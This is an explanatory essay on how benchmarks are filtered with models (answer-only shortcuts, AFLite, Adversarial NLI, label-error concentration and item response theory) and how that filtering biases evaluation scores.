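Newer models are better at recovering the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), two researchers classified the strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these were associated with wrong answers. In others, the model recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When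 a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as tentative evidence, even though it passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned cues they had planted in the options.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues applied the idea to three of the filtered commonsense tests. They counted a correct answer as a shortcut only if the model's guess at the question did not match the original. GPT-5 judged whether the two matched, and it agreed with human judges on 82% of a validation sample.

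| Test | Right from the answers alone | Counted as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| Social IQa | 52% | 23% |

This correction probably makes HellaSwag look better than it is. Models had to answer before supplying the missing question, so a model could recognise the human-written ending by its style and then make up a context to suit it. A match between the made-up context and the real one shows that the ending reveals roughly what came before, but not that the model chose the ending for that reason.

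The last column also includes lucky guesses. If each vote on a Social IQa question was either informed or a blind guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, a score of 52% would include 24 points of luck, which would account for all of the supposed shortcuts. The same rough calculation gives 5 points of luck on HellaSwag and 12 on PIQA, which leaves shortcuts on about 9% and 8% of the questions.

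The questions counted as shortcuts don't seem to raise scores. Ten models that saw the full questions averaged 74% on HellaSwag's shortcut questions and 79% on the others. The averages were 86% and 92% on PIQA, and they didn't differ on Social IQa.

Results from small fine-tuned models are stronger evidence that HellaSwag's endings contain cues to the right answer. T5-Large scored 72.1% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, but close to chance on ARC with the same method. It has much less world knowledge than the models that did well on ARC from the options alone, so on HellaSwag it probably relied on statistical differences between human and machine writing. ARC has far less training data, which may explain part of the gap.

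### Why a score near chance is weak evidence

Some models score higher than others when they see only the answer options, without the question. Branco and colleagues found that on ARC, RoBERTa scored 24.5% this way, about the same as guessing, while COMET(BART) scored 34.4% after the same kind of training. If they had tested only RoBERTa, ARC's options would have seemed to contain no clues to the correct answer.

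Chandak and colleagues explain why any single result is only a lower bound. Suppose a model sees one answer at a time, and right and wrong answers are equally common. If P(a) is the probability of text a among the right answers and Q(a) its probability among the wrong ones, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ · TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

TV is the total variation distance between the right and wrong answers, which is 0 when the two sets look the same and 1 when they never overlap. If 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones contain some trait and nothing else separates them, TV is 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is 60%. A model that doesn't detect the trait will score 50%, and its score won't show that 60% was possible.

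Their Qwen3-4B detected such traits in GoldenSwag, whose builders had removed questions that most of their untrained models could answer without the context. After fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The higher score may be due to GoldenSwag's source rather than to cues added by the cleaning. Nearly all of GoldenSwag comes from WikiHow, where the endings are longer and give a classifier more text to work with.

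Qwen also scored 51% on MMMU-Pro without the image or the question, compared with 10% for guessing. That figure needs more caution because it combines the standard questions with screenshot versions of the same questions. When a benchmark had no training set, Chandak and colleagues trained on a random half of it. Unless they kept both versions of each question in the same half, about half of the held-out questions would have had a copy in the training data. A model that memorised those copies and guessed on the rest would score 55%.

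Even a perfect answers-only classifier can't detect cues that connect the answer to the question. In a test where every answer is right for one question and wrong for another, it would score exactly 50%. If the right answer also always repeated a word from the question and the wrong one never did, a program that counted shared words would score 100%. This is why adding a single word of the premise raised the score of the hypothesis-only model for SNLI. Gopher's 50.8% on WinoGrande is therefore evidence against cues in the text after the blank, but not against patterns that span the whole sentence, like the one in the climbing questions.

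### When every simple pattern counts as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, avoid having to decide which patterns are legitimate. They argue that in a complex language task, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature should carry any information about the answer. For a feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, and k equally common labels y, this means

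p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k

By this standard, "tin can" is a spurious cue if it appears mostly in wrong solutions, even if that is because tin cans really are poor tools for most jobs. The argument for such a strict rule is that context can reverse what almost any word suggests, so a model that has learned to reject solutions that mention tin cans will fail when a tin can is the right tool.

Gardner and colleagues show that human bias makes this standard harder to meet as a dataset grows, and they derive a statistical test for deviations from it. The z-score that Wu and colleagues used to filter SNLI is a test of this kind. Suppose that writers slightly prefer some word in right answers, so that 52% of its appearances are in right answers. After 100 appearances, z is 0.4, which could easily be chance. After 10,000, z is 4, which is unlikely to be chance. The writers' bias is no stronger, but there is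 now enough data to detect it, and perhaps enough for a model to learn it. Gardner and colleagues report that models pick up milder biases than those found in earlier studies.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that trying to remove all such correlations cannot succeed. Too little balancing leaves cues that stronger models will find, while too much removes real knowledge. A dataset of four invented sentences, each labelled sensible or absurd, is enough to show both problems.

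| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| She drank the coffee | sensible |
| She ate the bread | sensible |
| She drank the bread | absurd |
| She ate the coffee | absurd |

Every word appears equally often under both labels, so the set meets the single-word standard. Yet "drank" and "coffee" together always indicate the label "sensible". A builder who treats that pair as another cue has to balance pairs as well, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, while PIQA has 16,113 training questions. And the pair predicts the label because people drink coffee, which is the common sense the dataset was supposed to test.

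A defender of the strict standard could answer that richer contexts solve this. If the coffee in a story has frozen solid, eating it makes sense and drinking it doesn't. With as many stories about frozen coffee as about hot coffee, the pair "ate" and "coffee" no longer predicts the label, and answering correctly requires reading the story and knowing something about ice. This works well for a test set but less well for training data, because a model trained on those stories would learn that people are as likely to eat coffee as to drink it. The label is also still predictable from a combination of three words, "frozen", "ate" and "coffee". Something in the text has to determine the label, so the builder has to decide when using such a pattern counts as understanding rather than relying on a cue.

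In Niven and Kao's mirrored version of the argument-comprehension test, each item has a copy that differs only in the claim and has the opposite answer. A model that sees only the reason and the two assumptions therefore gets identical inputs with opposite answers, and it scored exactly 50.0% in the experiments of Branco and colleagues. But RoBERTa scored 78.5% when given the claim and the assumptions without the reason, compared with 83.1% on the full items. BERT had scored only 53% on the full mirrored items.

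This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument, which implies that a stronger model would find patterns that survived the balancing. Branco and colleagues also suspect complex shortcuts. Yet in one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the two candidate assumptions are that other search engines redirect to Google and that they do not. Anyone who knows what a monopoly is can pick the second assumption without seeing the reason.

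## Whether a test filtered by one model is fair to others

Choosing questions that a model gets wrong lowers that model's score, whether or not any spurious cues remain. Bowman points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero, as long as the model makes some mistakes.

Another model's score on the filtered test depends on which mistakes it shares with the filter model. For example, three hypothetical models might answer 1,000 valid questions. Model A, the filter, gets 200 wrong. Model B gets 100 wrong, all of which A also missed. Model C gets 200 wrong, but A missed only 40 of those. The test builder keeps the 200 questions that A got wrong.

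| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 200 that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% |

B makes half as many mistakes as C but scores 30 points lower on the filtered test. Real filters are less extreme, though GPT and BERT each scored lower on the version of aNLI that it had been used to filter.

Some of the filter model's low score can also be bad luck. *Phantom Gains*, a 2026 paper on measuring self-improvement, selected maths problems by how often a model solved them. The model's average solve rate was 52.2% on the eight tries used for selection and 55.2% on 128 separate tries, which the paper calls regression to the mean. A model can therefore seem to improve on a filtered test just by taking it again.

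### Questions written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the filter while crowd workers were writing the questions. Each worker received a short passage and one of the three SNLI labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds, and after each try they saw the probabilities the model gave to the labels. When the model misclassified a hypothesis, two other workers checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The test sets contain only questions that the model misclassified and that passed this check.

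The opponent in round 1 was BERT-Large. In rounds 2 and 3 it was a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would be expected to score 33%. XLNet is from the same period but was pretrained with a different method.

| Model | Training data | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
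| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | All, with the three rounds | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | All, with the three rounds | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | All, with the three rounds | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

The first two rows show the selection problem. RoBERTa scores four points higher than BERT on MultiNLI, 48 points higher on the questions written to fool BERT, and several points lower on those written to fool RoBERTa.

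Further training narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Nie and colleagues report that both BERT and XLNet beat RoBERTa on the last two rounds. But their comparison with BERT uses a RoBERTa model that had not trained on round 3. With the same training data, RoBERTa does slightly better than BERT but still worse than XLNet.

The procedure also left cues in the hypotheses. A RoBERTa given only the hypothesis scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the RoBERTa given the full input.

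### Eighteen filter models on four datasets

Writing new questions against each model is expensive, but AFLite can filter the same questions with any number of models. Phang and colleagues did this with 18, from a small relative of BERT pretrained on about a million words to DeBERTa-v3-Large. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, Social IQa and Cosmos QA, a commonsense reading test. To filter only the evaluation questions, they changed the algorithm:

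1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training set, and use it to compute embeddings for the other training questions and the evaluation questions.
2. Run AFLite on the training questions as usual, with 64 linear classifiers in each round.
3. In every round, have the same classifiers answer the evaluation questions as well. Delete each one that at least 75% of them get right, with no limit on the number.
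4. Separately fine-tune all 18 models on the unfiltered training set, and test them on the evaluation questions that remain.

All 64 classifiers answer every evaluation question, so the predictability scores, unlike WinoGrande's, don't become less reliable as the data shrink. The researchers ran both the filtering and the fine-tuning with three random seeds and averaged the results.

Filtering with a stronger model lowered almost every score. Before filtering, the 18 models scored between 60.2% and 90.8% on MultiNLI. After filtering with DeBERTa-v3-Large, none scored above 45%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model got stronger. This may be because a weak filter model keeps questions on which simple rules give the wrong answer, and weak models rely on the same rules.

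The ranking of the models changed with the filter model. On Social IQa and Cosmos QA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on SNLI and MultiNLI the strongest filter models scrambled the order. Some of this must be noise, because if 18 models fall within 10 points of each other, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart on average, while the standard error of a score on 2,000 questions would be about one point.

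Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up, and none rose when they were the filter.

Phang and colleagues compared these results with tests that people had written against a model. They trained the models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. About half scored at chance on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, but the largest DeBERTa models did better and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. AdversarialQA, a reading test with separate sets of questions written against three models, was also harder for every model when the questions were written against a stronger one. The pattern is similar to AFLite's, but there is less evidence for it because only BERT-Large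 and RoBERTa-Large were both used to create the questions and tested on them.

### Abilities that drop out of the test

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) raises an objection to filtering besides unfair ranking, which is that a filter can remove questions about abilities the test should cover. If the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation survive, and a later model that is bad at negation loses almost no points. Model C in the first table benefits this way, because 160 of its 200 mistakes are on questions the filter removed.

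Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering a test with one model rewards other models for being "different without being better". A developer could avoid the filter model's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary tests and improve their coverage, labels and size.

Making a test large enough to detect small differences in accuracy is the expensive part. The number of questions needed to detect a difference d at accuracy p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/d². Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% therefore takes about 12 times as many questions as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%, though Bowman and Dahl put the ratio at 100. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten judgements each would cost more than $1 million. Filtering is attractive because the budget goes to questions that models still get wrong.

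*Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting questions as Adversarial NLI did, defends the approach by arguing that benchmarks have to change as models do. It recommends testing on every past round and on good static tests, and collecting questions against models with several architectures. Static tests would restore most of the missing coverage, but they would not make the adversarial rounds fair to the models that shaped them. The paper also concedes that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet.

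The choice of reference model can also affect when researchers stop making a task harder. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised 23 reasoning tasks for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* until two Google models each scored below 70% on every one. One task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer had little effect, because the reference model wrote a line of Python to compute the answer. The researchers then replaced some terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If the reference model hadn't used code, they might have stopped earlier and left the task too easy for models that did.

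Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparisons between the reference models and others may not be fair. The reference model for reasoning scored 20.2% overall, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not a reference model, scored 44.8%. Some of that gap may come from the selection. But DeepSeek R1, also not a reference model, scored only 6.8%, so other differences between models can outweigh the selection's effect.

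### How label errors concentrate

Because filters tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys, these make up a larger share of the test afterwards. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions (5%) are mislabelled, and a filter removes 70% of the sound questions but only 10% of the mislabelled ones. That leaves 2,850 sound questions and 450 mislabelled ones, or 13.6% mislabelled. In general, if m is the original share of mislabelled questions, and the filter keeps a share a of those and a share b of the sound ones, the new share is

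m′ = m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b)

A stronger filter model makes the problem worse. If it removed 95% of the sound questions and still only 10% of the mislabelled ones, 48.6% of the questions in the final test would be mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues' results on SNLI and MultiNLI follow this pattern. Five workers had labelled each evaluation pair. On MultiNLI, 88.5% of their labels matched the official one before filtering, 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. The lowest possible figure is 60%, because each pair needed three matching votes to enter the dataset. Agreement was about 91% for the pairs AFLite removed in its first round. Low agreement can result from difficult or ambiguous questions as well as wrong labels, but it is consistent with the ten-point fall in human accuracy on filtered SNLI.

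Adversarial NLI gives more direct evidence. Checkers confirmed 62% of the questions that seemed to fool the model in round 1, but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3, when the model was stronger.

Other faults can concentrate in the same way. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams, used 17 models to identify 1,437 hard questions. Only 372 of these (26%) contained enough context to be answerable, although about three-quarters of the whole collection was classed as context-complete. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also describes grading errors, in which the key is right but an automatic grader rejects a correct answer written in a different form. A filter that relied on that grader would keep such questions too.

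### Checking before or after filtering

WinoGrande's workers checked every question before AFLite ran. For SWAG and HellaSwag, workers judged endings that had passed the filter. To compare the two orders, suppose each check in the example catches 80% of labelling errors and never rejects a sound question.

| Procedure | Checks needed | Mislabelled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 13.6% |
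| One check of each question, before filtering | 10,000 | 3.1% |
| One check of each question, after filtering | 3,300 | 3.1% |
| Up to three checks of each question, after filtering | under 10,000 | 0.1% |

The order makes no difference to the result of a single check, but checking afterwards takes a third of the work, so the builder can do more checks. The last row shows a better result than real checkers would achieve, because they tend to miss the same ambiguous questions.

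Checking the questions afterwards worked well for Adversarial NLI. An expert who reviewed 500 development questions from each round found problems in only 3% to 4% of them. HellaSwag's checks left far more faults and also made the test easier again.

Several recent benchmarks put the human check last. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, ran three models twice on each problem, marked a problem as potentially hard if any run failed, and then had people remove the noisy and ambiguous ones. The check can take very little work when the test is small. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, manually reviewed the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in one exam had wrong answer keys.

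### Weaker filters and mixed panels

Filtering with a weaker model does less damage to the labels, as the agreement figures for MultiNLI suggest, but it also makes the test less difficult, as HellaSwag found with BERT-Base. AFLite's linear classifiers are weak filters. Bowman accepts that they avoid the most direct way to push a model's score to zero, but he argues that they can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

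Filters that hide part of the question, like those for MMMU-Pro and VSI-Bench, are probably fairer because they don't select questions that the filter model fails when it sees the whole question. They could still favour models whose background knowledge differs from the filter model's. Repeating the 18-model experiment with partial-input filters would show how much this matters.

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied panel of models so that no one model is especially disadvantaged. The panel has to include different kinds of models. Rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI used a group of models as the opponent, but all of them were RoBERTas, so RoBERTa scored about 20% on those rounds. A panel also doesn't solve the labelling problem. Phan and colleagues used six models to screen the text-only questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and many questions with disputed answer keys still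 got through.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks whether its filtering panel skewed the results. The panel had models from five families, but only two scored higher than models from outside the panel. Systematic bias should have affected all five, and the two were already known for strong safety training. Comparing families can't fully separate the filter's effect from model quality, so the researchers also subtracted each model's average and each question's average before looking for a remaining advantage.

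If the models used to select the questions are also the models being tested, every score depends on the selection. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), on language models that judge other models' answers, describes a hard subset of 245 questions that at least one of its seven judges got wrong. To offset the bias, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro create 139 more hard questions by altering the answers in a separate sample. Factual fabrications made up 62% of the first set and 28% of the second, so the two sets test rather different things.

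Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, filter questions with a panel of nine models but don't require the models to fail. They run each model 40 times on each question and keep the question if at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. This removes questions that all nine nearly always pass or nearly always fail, which should include many with a wrong answer key.

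### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Wang and colleagues then place models and questions on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ passes a question of difficulty β is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes it half the time, and one whose ability is higher by 1 passes it 73% of the time. Models can then take different questions and still get comparable scores. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, the procedure generates questions near that model's level and uses the panel to estimate how difficult they are.

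More detailed versions give each question extra parameters. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), which applies the method to 29 datasets, includes how sharply a question separates similar models and how often a weak model gets it right for spurious reasons. Land and Bikel add an upper limit d to the probability of a right answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the sharpness, b the difficulty and c the lower limit. For a sound question, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will get it right. If stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the question if the second fit is better.

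They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions, and GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. It combined the judgments of several strong models, so its verdicts are not independent of the answers models tend to give. Simply counting how many of the ten best models gave a different answer from the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

These methods can't repair every filtered test. If all the models give the same wrong answer to a question, the fit has no differences between them to use, and Land and Bikel analyse those questions separately. The simplest form also assumes that a question harder for one model is harder for all of them, but filtering tends to select questions that are unusually hard for one model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this form to pairs from a collection of 56 benchmarks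 and caution that many benchmarks may not measure a single ability.

### Reporting both scores

A simpler remedy is to publish each model's scores on both the filtered questions and the full set. In the example with models A, B and C, the full-set scores would show that B is better than C.

*MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of finding errors in medical reasoning, reports scores on both the full test and a hard subset. The subset has 700 of the 6,500 test items, chosen partly because GPT-4o-mini had failed the original medical question on all eight tries. Nine stronger models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test, and one scored the same, so the paper calls the subset a model-dependent stress test rather than a uniformly harder one. Without the full-test scores, readers might have assumed that the selection made the test much harder.

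To report both scores, a builder has to keep some of the removed questions for testing. WinoGrande released its removed questions as training data, so they are no use for testing a model trained on the usual training set.
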